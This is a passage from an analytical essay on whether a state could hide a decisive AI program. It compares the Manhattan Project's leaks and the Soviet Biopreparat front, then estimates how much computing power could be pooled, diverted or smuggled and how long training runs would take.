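The most damaging leaks came from Los Alamos in 1944 and 1945, and project security learned of them only after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had come with the British team, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. He had been passing on secrets since 1941, at first in Britain, though the National Counterintelligence Center dates his first disclosures to June 1945.

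Theodore Hall, an American physicist, offered to help the Soviets in late 1944, when he had just turned 19. He and Fuchs did not know about each other, so Moscow could check one man's reports against the other's. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant in the workshops, supplied cruder information.

#### Kodak's fogged film

In the Trinity test on July 16, 1945, the Army exploded an atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, and wind carried fallout as far as Indiana. Some of it contaminated cardboard at a mill that supplied Kodak, and spots appeared on film packed in that cardboard. Julian Webb, a Kodak scientist, measured the radiation, ruled out the natural radioactive materials that had caused such spots before, and traced it to the test.

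Kodak's film fogged after the bomb had been announced, which contradicts the popular story, told in Veritasium's *The Nuclear Fallout They Kept Secret*, that Kodak detected the bomb before anyone else had figured it out. The mill made the contaminated cardboard on August 6, the day President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, and film packed in it took about two weeks to fog. ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)* also dates the first spots to shortly after Hiroshima. By the time Webb skillfully traced the source of the contamination, everyone already knew about the bomb.

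The government soon deliberately disclosed much more. On August 12 it released the Smyth Report, a general technical account of the project, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who says Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve.

### How well the precedent fits AI

Groves had to keep his secret for about three years. An AI program might need secrecy for less time, if Kokotajlo is right that the last few months matter most. But rivals can start watching a data center as soon as construction begins, so the state might have to explain the building for years before it had a decisive system to hide.

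An AI program would also need far fewer people, which would help against gossip but much less against spies. The Soviets got their best information from Los Alamos, which had at most a couple of thousand contract employees, a tiny part of the project's workforce.

The war made secrecy easier for Groves. Editors obeyed a request that had no legal force, and members of Congress voted for money on trust. Officials could appeal to workers' patriotism and desire for victory, as the Nuclear Museum's *Media Censorship* describes. The country also had many other secret military projects, so guards and fences did not look unusual. A peacetime American program could not count on any of this. China's government controls the press and has no opposition party to satisfy, so it would need much less voluntary help.

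Germany had no satellites, and its aircraft could not reach Tennessee and return, so Groves could put a huge plant in a remote valley and worry mainly about the neighbors. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that a state trying the same today would have to account for satellites.

Rivals also know far more about what is possible in AI than Heisenberg knew about bombs. No company in 1944 sold anything like an atomic bomb, so he had little to judge the Americans by except his own slow progress. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) stresses that in AI, by contrast, private companies do most of the work and provide most of the investment. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* adds that developers build on known mathematics and model designs. If a state acquires 100,000 chips, its rivals can look at what companies have done with the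 same number and assume that the state can do about as well. They could still miss a secret breakthrough in methods, but they would be very unlikely to repeat Heisenberg's mistake.

A state could hide a secret data center among commercial ones. The Manhattan Project lacked this kind of cover because uranium enrichment plants had no ordinary use in 1944.

Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. Quoting two other writers, she points out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful AI model for the public to use and improve. She is mainly concerned about the harm users could do with such a model. A secret state program would not release its models, so on this point it would resemble the Manhattan Project more closely than a company does. The difference still matters for secrecy, because companies' releases give rivals a standard of comparison.

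Spying on the scale of the Soviet effort would do more damage to an AI program than it did to the Manhattan Project. Even with the bomb's design, the Soviet Union had to build its own reactors and plants. Wellerstein cites estimates that this work took about 600,000 people, and the first Soviet test came only in 1949. A model's weights are the finished product, so a state that stole them and had enough chips could be using the model within days.

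A defender of secrecy could reply that modern states are much better at watching their workers. Groves's agents had to pose as hotel clerks and gamblers to follow suspects. A state can now record every file a researcher opens, track their phone and search their messages automatically. This would make weights or long documents much harder to smuggle out.

Groves's worst failures came from people he had chosen to trust. He accepted Fuchs because the British had vouched for him and the project needed physicists. He also cleared Oppenheimer, whom he considered essential, despite a security officer's warning that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Oppenheimer turned out not to be a spy, but a state in a hurry to build AI would take similar risks with talented researchers. Monitoring also does little against an informant who repeats a test result from memory. Even the NSA,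 with some of the best surveillance tools in the world, failed to stop Edward Snowden, a contractor, from leaving with a huge number of its documents in 2013.

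## How Biopreparat hid behind civilian institutes

In the 1970s the Soviet Union put much of its biological weapons work inside Biopreparat, an organization that also made vaccines and antibiotics. This gave the weapons program a civilian cover that the Manhattan Project had lacked.

Biological weapons are microbes or toxins prepared for use against people, livestock or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in April 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union broke the treaty for more than fifteen years, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, while running the largest known biological weapons program. Western governments found out how large it was only in 1989.

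Most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked in the civilian half of the program. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen of its former scientists for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarizes their findings. Russia keeps the archives closed, has made it a crime to reveal details, and still lets no outsiders into the military's laboratories.

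### Why the program grew after the ban

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the work had stalled. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones pointless. Soviet biology was also weak because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and had banned rival theories.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money for genetic engineering, which Western laboratories were just developing. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how he got it by presenting the new science as a source of weapons. Several former weapons scientists said Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and mainly wanted influence and research funds. If they were right, the cover was convincing partly because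 one of its main architects really did want the civilian science.

The United States had announced the end of its own biological weapons program in November 1969, but Soviet officials suspected a trick. American intelligence had given them some reason to by running a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret biological weapons program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake."

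Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet Union at first opposed a treaty banning only biological weapons, then changed its position in 1971. That same year, its leaders secretly ordered an expansion of its own biological weapons program. The treaty made secrecy more urgent, since the Soviet Union could not admit to having the weapons without admitting that it had broken the treaty. Keeping them secret meant they could not deter its enemies, but the Soviet Union hoped to surprise those enemies in a war with diseases they had no defense against.

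### How the front worked

In 1971 the state issued a secret decree that gave priority to biotechnology for military use and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. In 1974 it issued an open decree calling for more biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The open decree provided an innocent explanation for the new laboratories.

Biopreparat opened in April 1974 under the government agency for the microbiological industry. It soon took over two chemical factories, at Berdsk and Omutninsk, established by decrees in the late 1950s. Both were designed to make ordinary microbiological products in peacetime and switch to weapons in wartime. Biopreparat also took most of the key staff of a military bureau that had developed technology for such plants.

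Biopreparat was officially civilian, but it took its orders from the Ministry of Defense's 15th Directorate, which ran the whole weapons program. Its successive heads were reserve generals and colonels. In 1974 a Defense Ministry general invited Vladimir Pasechnik, a Leningrad polymer scientist, to start his own institute, with an unlimited budget to hire staff and buy Western equipment.

Biopreparat did real civilian work. By 1988 it had about 40 facilities in 15 cities and controlled the country's production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines. Kanatzhan Alibekov, a senior manager who later took the name Ken Alibek, negotiated with Western drug companies. He had earlier run a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Officially he was deputy director of a fertilizer and pesticide maker, but the plant had a production line ready to make weapons-grade anthrax in a war.

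Soviet officials called a cover story a "legend." Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, explains how they prepared one for every secret activity. People heard different stories depending on how much they already knew:

- Outsiders and most employees heard that the institutes did peaceful research, such as developing vaccines.
- A local official who grew curious heard that the work was defensive and therefore secret. This was easy to believe because the country had a real program to defend itself against biological attack, called Problem 5.
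- Scientists in the secret laboratories attended briefings at which the KGB, the security service, told them that the United States was making such weapons too.

Much of Problem 5 took place in the anti-plague institutes, a Health Ministry network that protected the country from dangerous diseases. Their scientists generally did not know about Ferment, the program to develop weapons against people, but they helped it by reporting, under orders, especially virulent microbes they found in the field to Biopreparat and the military. From 1983, one institute in Volgograd also supplied Biopreparat with the bacteria that cause glanders and melioidosis, two serious diseases that can infect people, and Biopreparat scientists turned the bacteria into weapons.

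Pasechnik said that over the two years after his institute opened in 1981, he realized he was not running the civilian vaccine project the general had promised him. A defector has an obvious reason to say he was deceived, but his story fits what other scientists told Zilinskas about the cover stories.

### How large it was

| What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People in the whole weapons program | Up to 65,000 |
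| People in Biopreparat | 30,000 to 40,000 |
| Biopreparat experts on deadly microbes | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Biopreparat sites | 18 to about 40 |
| Institutes and plants under all kinds of civilian cover | Nearly 50 |
| Sites run directly by the military | 4 or 5 |

The estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 experts comes from the Federation of American Scientists. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the count of nearly 50 institutes and plants, which includes sites under the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. Counts of Biopreparat's own sites vary, probably because the higher ones include ordinary drug factories.

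Only a fraction of the 30,000 to 40,000 workers could have given the secret away. Many made medicines, and most scientists and technicians on the weapons projects did not know what their work was for. Still, probably thousands of people did know, far more than the few dozen whom Kokotajlo imagines overseeing a secret AI project, and they kept the secret from the West for about fifteen years.

### What the West knew, and when

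Western governments suspected that the program existed long before they knew its size. By the mid-1970s, American satellites had photographed Soviet plants with features such as tall incinerator stacks and refrigerated bunkers. These features could indicate a weapons plant, but a vaccine factory also needs to burn infected waste and keep its products cold. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge that American intelligence on the program was meager and often of doubtful value in the 1970s, and only a little better in the 1980s.

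#### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

The strongest early evidence came from an accident in early April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. The laboratory belonged to the Ministry of Defense, not to Biopreparat. According to Russian sources, a fault in the air-handling system let the spores out of a building where workers dried them for use in weapons. At least 68 people died, including 18 or more workers at a nearby ceramics factory.

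The Soviet government blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. A small Russian émigré magazine in Frankfurt published the first Western report in January 1980, and Western experts argued about the cause for more than a decade. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, interviewed Soviet health officials in Moscow in 1986 and found the government's explanation plausible.

Meselson changed his mind after leading a team to the city in June 1992. The team asked families where each victim had lived and worked. The homes formed no clear pattern, but the workplaces lay directly downwind of the laboratory. In 2016, geneticists reconstructed the strain's DNA from preserved tissue and found no sign that anyone had engineered it.

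The Sverdlovsk leak was good evidence that the military worked with anthrax, but it revealed nothing to outsiders about Biopreparat or its genetic engineering. It may even have helped Biopreparat grow, because after the accident the military closed the Sverdlovsk production plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk, a Biopreparat site with a civilian cover.

#### Pasechnik's defection

Pasechnik became unhappy with his work in the mid-1980s and in 1988 began planning to leave, but the authorities had never let him travel abroad. In 1989 they allowed him to go to France to sign a contract for laboratory equipment. He went to the British embassy in Paris instead. Most accounts date his defection to October, although Zilinskas puts it in March.

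He told British intelligence that the program was ten times larger than Britain and the United States had estimated. He also convinced them that Soviet scientists had engineered plague bacteria to resist antibiotics. His account changed Western understanding of the program far more than satellite images or the Sverdlovsk leak had, because he had run an institute and could explain what the buildings were for.

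Pasechnik spent several years talking privately to intelligence officers, and a British newspaper published his story only in 1994. For several years, Western governments knew much of what the Soviet Union had hidden, while their own citizens did not.

#### The 1991 visits

Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and President George H. W. Bush used Pasechnik's account to press Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to admit inspectors. In January 1991 a British and American team visited four sites. Soviet staff had stripped laboratories of equipment and sterilized the large production tanks. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technicians admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them.

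The visit went badly for the inspectors, who already knew from a defector's account what to look for. Without that account, they might have concluded that the site was a slightly unusual vaccine institute.

#### Alibek's account

Alibek, by then Biopreparat's first deputy director, joined a return visit to American laboratories and concluded that the United States had no offensive program. He resigned in January 1992 and moved to America that October. He had seen far more of Biopreparat than Pasechnik had, and he confirmed that it was huge. President Boris Yeltsin also admitted in 1992 that the program had existed, but Russia went back to denying it under Vladimir Putin.

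Historians accept Alibek's general picture but dispute several of his claims:

- He suggested that the Red Army spread tularemia, a bacterial disease, among German troops near Stalingrad in 1942. Other historians point out that the disease was already common in the area, and that neither army recorded such an attack.
- He described plans to deliver germs by ballistic missile. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviet Union never completed or tested a germ warhead for its SS-18 missile.
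- He said the military could produce smallpox at Zagorsk, near Moscow, which no other source confirms.

Alibek also made some of his boldest statements after leaving the Soviet system. Before the Iraq War he said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but searchers later found no biological weapons in Iraq. A defector can be right about his own institute but unreliable on other subjects. A rival that relied on one AI researcher's account of a secret program would face the same problem, perhaps with much less time to resolve it.

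#### What stayed secret

The program kept some secrets even after Pasechnik and Alibek defected. Neither man had taken part in the military's most sensitive planning, and no one from the Defense Ministry has spoken truthfully about it. Historians still do not know whom the Soviet Union meant to attack with its germs, or in what circumstances.

In the early 1990s, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners about military strategy. The two resulting volumes never mention biology, even though Pasechnik had already defected. Zilinskas thinks very few people on the General Staff knew about the program.

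The record fits the view that a state can hide a program's size and abilities better than its existence. It also counts against the view that rivals would certainly discover a large program in time. The West had satellites, spies and an accident to investigate, and still underestimated the effort by a factor of ten.

### What secrecy cost the science

In his 1999 memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek wrote that biological weapons were "cheap, easy to make, and easy to use." The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), which argues that bioweapons programs are slow and expensive and rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend.

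Her main reason is that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by working together and cannot fully write it down. A scientist may follow a colleague's recipe exactly and still fail to grow a microbe that the colleague grows every week. Secrecy makes this worse by separating people who could help each other. In an earlier article with the same main title, Ouagrham-Gormley found that covert programs have more trouble than others for this reason.

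Tight control brought the Soviet program other problems. Her interviewees described political interference and the presence of KGB agents, according to a review from the Arms Control Association. Another review, on the scholarly forum ISSF, says that rigid planning, shortages, interference and secrecy led scientists to focus on following procedure and sometimes to fake results. Scientists have less reason to fear being caught faking results when nobody outside can check their work.

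It is hard to tell how much of the damage came from secrecy alone. Central planning and shortages also slowed open Soviet industries, and Lysenko had set genetics back before Biopreparat existed. Ouagrham-Gormley considers the American program weak because of poor coordination and low priority, even though it ended before the treaty banned such work and so did not have to hide in the same way.

The Soviet program also achieved a great deal despite the secrecy. Its scientists altered bacteria to survive antibiotics. They tried to combine different viruses, and to hide a virus inside a bacterium so that an antibiotic that killed the bacterium would release the virus. Compartmentation did not always cause duplicated work either, because the military could take useful results from the anti-plague institutes without telling the institutes why.

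Claims about how much the program produced need more caution. The ISSF review says the Soviet Union made hundreds of tons of anthrax, but the best-documented figure is an estimate that the Stepnogorsk plant could have made about 300 metric tons in ten months. Stepnogorsk was a reserve plant for wartime, so the estimate does not show that it ever made that much.

Biopreparat is therefore better evidence that a state can hide a large program than that it can hide a decisive one. The Soviet General Staff thought that engineered germs might decide some kinds of war. But after almost two decades, Biopreparat's scientists had not produced a working germ warhead for the country's largest missile, and the state had never used the weapons to gain an advantage over its rivals.

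### Could an AI company serve as a front?

1. A civilian AI company has ordinary reasons to buy chips, build data centers, hire leading researchers and protect its methods.
2. The same chips can serve the public during the day and train a secret system at night.
3. Most employees do not need to know what every chip is computing.
4. So a state could hide a decisive program inside a company whose size surprises nobody.

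Hiding an AI system inside a civilian company would in some ways be easier than what the Soviet Union did. Inspectors who later visited Berdsk, Omutninsk and Pokrov, an Agriculture Ministry site, found chambers for testing germs in the air and space for lines to fill weapons, neither of which a civilian factory has much use for. A secret AI system needs no such special rooms. Before an inspection, a company could also copy the weights onto a few disks and delete them from its servers, which is much quicker than sterilizing a row of production tanks. If inspectors knew which computer records to ask for, the company would still have to explain gaps in them.

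The company might need to keep only a small part of the work secret. It could openly train and sell a general model while a small team trained one copy further to break into military networks. Most of its researchers would resemble the scientists at the anti-plague institutes, who did honest work that helped a weapons program they knew nothing about. Outsiders who tested the public model would learn roughly how good the secret one was at ordinary tasks, but could badly underestimate its hacking ability.

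A civilian front is most convincing when it hides a small AI system. A much larger system would be harder to hide, because frontier AI needs far more electricity than growing microbes and depends on scarce chips, which are often imported. Biopreparat bought some equipment in the West, but fermentation tanks and laboratory supplies are common goods with many buyers. An AI company could explain why it wanted 100,000 chips, but it could not easily hide them from rivals, who would know roughly what that many can train.

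The secret work would also take chips away from the company's customers. Biopreparat could divert capacity from its civilian work because it had no shareholders and controlled the country's supply of essential medicines. A private AI company that gave a third of its chips to the state would probably fall behind its competitors unless the state paid it, and auditors or investors might notice the payments. A state-owned company or a national cloud service like the one in Arnold's example would have fewer people to satisfy.

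Cover stories would also work less well on the people closest to the system. A biologist can grow a microbe without knowing that someone else will put it in a bomb, but an AI researcher with access to a model can give it a task and see what it does. The company would therefore have to keep the secret model away from anyone who did not already know its purpose, including many of the people best able to improve it.

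On the other hand, those who did know about the project might have less reason to betray it. Pasechnik said that thinking about his institute's work kept him awake at night. That work also broke a treaty, whereas no treaty bans a state from training a powerful AI model. An engineer who believed that the project was legal and that rivals were doing the same might never try to defect. Without a treaty ban, the state might not need a front either, and could admit to a classified program while hiding what its systems could do.

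A famous company would also be a poor place to hide a secret project from foreign spies. Western intelligence paid little attention to Soviet microbiology for much of the Cold War, while Harris and Harris think China has already penetrated every leading American AI lab. If they are right, a secret project inside one of those labs would be within reach of Chinese spies. The state could choose an obscure company instead, but then would have to explain why that company needed so many chips.

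## How much computing power a secret program could obtain

A state that hides its program behind a front company or on a military base still has to get the chips. It can openly pool the country's computing power, divert part of what its industry makes or buys, or smuggle chips in from abroad. Pooling could give a program the equivalent of tens of millions of H100 chips, but everyone would know about it. Diversion and smuggling are easier to hide but yield far less.

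### Who owns the world's AI chips

Most AI chips have a known owner. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to particular companies, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

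Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but Epoch was almost certainly counting H100e. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* also relies on Epoch's data and gives the world total as 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on smuggling, equates 660,000 H100e with roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. The difference matters because one new chip can count for more than one H100e. In the largest smuggling case on Epoch's list, about 80,000 chips equal 141,000 H100e.

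Much of the unexplained 3.36 million H100e probably sits in ordinary companies too small for Epoch to follow, so the figure likely overstates what a secret program could have. Some may also be chips smuggled into China. Epoch's smuggling report implies that China had made or legally bought about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025, which is close to the 1.12 million in the ownership count. If that count left out smuggled chips, they would be among the 3.36 million.

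Epoch's figures imply that China has about 2 million H100e of computing power in total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million, based on one analyst's estimate of how much Chinese AI companies need. A colleague who added up the supply of chips got nearly the same number before the two compared notes. The first analyst admits to a lot of guesswork, though, and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. A secret program with 100,000 H100e would not show up in the national total, because estimates of that total differ by 800,000.

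### Pooling a nation's chips in the open

A government would get the most computing power by taking over its companies' chips. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what the United States could achieve by the end of 2027 if it combined private chips in one project and spent as heavily as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program. Those programs peaked at about 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP, or $122 billion and $244 billion a year today.

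The headline estimate is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4. It lies between the results of two calculations. The first assumes that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, four-fifths of it on hardware, and that chip performance per dollar improves by 30% a year. A 100-day training run at 40% utilization would then reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second extends the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumes that the United States keeps its share of the world's AI chips. This gives the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and a training run of around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

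The first calculation assumes that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers behind the usual figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the 16-bit rate, 27 million H100e would perform only about half the calculated number of operations in 100 days. The power estimate of 7.4 gigawatts is more than New York City uses on average, and it is probably too low. It seems to assume that a chip running at 40% of its top speed draws only 40% of its top power, but a chip running at that speed draws much more.

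However, 27 million H100e now looks modest. American cloud companies already hold about 16 million, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in April 2025, projected a world total of 100 million by December 2027. Even without new money, combining existing chips would give the project four to five times as much computing power as the largest single developer has, according to Berg and Ho's calculations.

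Berg and Ho assume that the project has money and political support. They leave out the rise in chip prices that its heavy buying would cause, and they warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off Nvidia's supply. The politics could be just as difficult. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that American labs and data centers are private property, that Congress controls spending, and that courts hear property claims. He is criticizing the AI Futures Project's scenario, but a president who tried to pool the country's chips would face the same obstacles.

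Each of those obstacles would also bring publicity. Cloud customers would lose service, shareholders would want compensation, and Congress would have to vote for the money. Berg and Ho do not say how secret their project would be, but it could hide only its contents, since rivals would know that it existed and roughly how many chips it had.

China might find it easier than the United States to pool chips, since its government faces much less resistance from companies and courts. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects Beijing to gather chips into clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese lab can nearly match the American ones, and to conceal its strengths and weaknesses. But even if China pooled all 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate, it would have about a tenth of the computing power of Berg and Ho's American project.

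### Diverting chips from domestic supply

A state that wants to hide the program itself could take only a small share of the country's chips. One percent of what American cloud companies hold is 160,000 H100e, nearly the size of xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025. Colossus had 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion, and it needed 300 megawatts of power, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

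An American intelligence agency could rent the chips from a cloud company under a classified contract instead of buying them. Nvidia's records would then show only a sale to one of its largest customers. The agency would probably need some arrangement like this to use companies' chips, because the public sector's share of AI supercomputing fell from 60% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, according to data from Pilz and colleagues.

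China can divert Huawei chips to a secret program as they leave the factory, and foreign analysts cannot check the company's customer list. But these chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. David Feith told Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Feith supports export controls, so he has a reason to stress the gap, but he based his figures on public data and the companies' product plans. A program using Huawei chips would need several times as many as one using Nvidia's, along with more power and floor space.

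A state can also stockpile early. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, news of planned American controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, leaked almost six months before the controls took effect, and Huawei used the time to buy a year's supply. A state planning a secret program could similarly set aside a few thousand finished chips from each shipment.

A state could not easily build a secret chip factory. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those chips. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that covert factories cannot produce frontier AI chips today because the plants would be too large and complex to hide.

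A secret program could not rely on ordinary phones and computers either. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could use in secret.

A state's civilian companies could help a secret program by renting chips abroad, which would free chips at home. Training the secret model itself on an American company's servers would be very reckless. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. Even the low figure is about a third of the total that Epoch's figures imply for China. The range is wide because cloud providers do not publish the number and may not even track it.

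### Smuggling chips from abroad

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a large black market has developed in response. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power and roughly what xAI had at the time.

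Epoch estimated the amount twice, once from the chips that went missing outside China and once from the chips on sale inside it.

For the missing chips, it listed cases that prosecutors and journalists reported in 2024 and 2025, totaling about 282,000 H100e. The cases range from a college student who smuggled six chips to two large cases that make up most of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a pass-through company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

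Epoch then lowered the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about 25% of smuggling is detected. This gave an estimate of about 530,000 H100e.

Epoch estimated the number of chips on sale by multiplying the number of sellers by the amount each one sold. Following earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, it assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It added an allowance for buyers who arrange smuggling without a broker. This gave about 700,000 H100e. Epoch ran both calculations thousands of times with different values for the uncertain numbers, then averaged the results.

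The two methods give fairly similar estimates, but they are not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Averaging them also makes the final range narrower than either method's own range. The biggest unknown is the detection rate. If authorities and journalists catch 80% of smuggling, the known cases make up most of the total, but if they catch only 10%, the total is ten times the known amount.

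Other estimates are lower. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and Epoch's estimate for that year is 169,000. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch used part of CNAS's method, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. CNAS (2025) also calculated that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, though the share could have been from 1% to 40%.

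A secret program could not easily obtain all 660,000 H100e in Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips. Smugglers sold them to many buyers, often in batches of a few hundred, and most of those buyers presumably want to keep them. But a state agency could buy some through a front, since selling smuggled chips is legal inside China. Buying 15% of them would give it about 100,000 H100e.

Large orders attract attention, though. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances was so big that Nvidia sent staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment. But Epoch includes the chips among its smuggling cases, so the visit evidently didn't stop the deal.

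### Diverting chips before an inspected agreement

The AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario also estimates how many chips China could hide. The figures assume an agreement between the United States and China that is verified by inspections, rather than current conditions.

The group's supplement on covert projects works roughly as follows:

1. China expects an agreement and begins diverting chips a year before it starts. Both the Chinese effort and the American search are competent.
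2. By the start of the agreement, China has between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power hidden away, without the United States having unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval.
3. The scenario's branch about a Chinese covert program gives it about 500,000 H100e, out of roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. About half of the 200 million go to AI research and development.
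4. The program's progress then depends on its chips and on how many of the legal projects' methods reach it. With so few chips, it needs the decade or more mentioned earlier.

With 200 million H100e in the world, the interval in the second step runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, or 0.1% to 1.4% of the total. The group's median was about 1.5 million H100e when it released the scenario, before allowing for detection. The same percentages of today's 20 million H100e would be only 20,000 to 280,000, but in a few years the same small share could be enough to support a very capable program.

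"Unambiguous evidence" is also a demanding standard. Under a treaty, the United States would need good proof before it accused China of cheating and risked the whole agreement. Today, a rival could respond to a strong suspicion by spying harder or building faster. The model therefore estimates how much computing power China could hide before a rival had unambiguous evidence, and rivals might suspect a program well before then.

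Without an agreement, a state could probably hide more computing power. It could divert chips for many years instead of just one and keep replacing them, while a state cheating on the agreement would have only the chips it had hidden at the start.

### How long a training run would take

Berg and Ho put the largest training run known in mid-2025, for xAI's Grok 3, at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a slightly larger run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take one chip 1.25 × 10¹² seconds. Dividing that time by the number of chips gives the length of the run.

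Pilz and colleagues found that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If that has continued, the largest training runs of late 2026 use around ten times as much compute as Grok 3 did. The last column therefore shows a run of that size.

| H100e in use | Comparable to | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Less than the cluster for Llama 3.1 | 4 years | 40 years |
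| 100,000 | About 15% of Epoch's median for smuggled chips | 145 days | 4 years |
| 500,000 | The hidden program in the AI Futures scenario | 29 days | 289 days |
| 660,000 | All of Epoch's median for smuggled chips | 22 days | 7 months |

A program with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips could match the best known model of early 2025 in about five months, but would need four years to match a training run on the scale of late 2026. By the end of those four years, its model would be badly out of date and its hardware nearly worthless, since Berg and Ho write off the value of chips over four years. With the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, even the smaller run would barely be worth starting.

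The formula overstates a secret program's usable computing power in one respect, because it treats all H100e as interchangeable. A training run also depends on fast connections between chips, and a mixture of smuggled Nvidia and domestic Huawei chips would be hard to use together. If the program kept its chips at many small sites to avoid notice, it would have to send a lot of data between them. The largest successful training run distributed across sites had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten.

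Programs in the open are also much larger. A run that took Berg and Ho's national project 100 days would take the hidden 500,000 H100e about 15 years.

### Why one training run is not enough

The final training run is only part of the work. Developers first try many designs on a small scale, because a mistake in a run that takes months is very expensive. Berg and Ho describe runs meant to reduce the risk of the next, larger one, and say these may be one reason GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. A covert program would need such experiments at least as much as a company does, since it could not ask outsiders what had gone wrong.

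If a program with 100,000 H100e used half for experiments and a quarter to run its existing models, 25,000 would remain for the final training run. The smaller run in the table would then take about 19 months instead of five. These shares are illustrative, but any realistic division would lengthen the run.

Running a finished model can take much less computing power than training it. Each token takes about two operations per parameter. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, an H100 working at 10% of its top speed could produce about 120 tokens a second. That is enough for two copies, each writing far faster than any person, so 10,000 H100e could run about 20,000 copies at once. The same chips could run fewer copies of a bigger model, or of one that reasons at length before it answers.

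Even so, 10,000 H100e would probably be plenty for the kind of search for software flaws described earlier, if the agency had stolen the weights.

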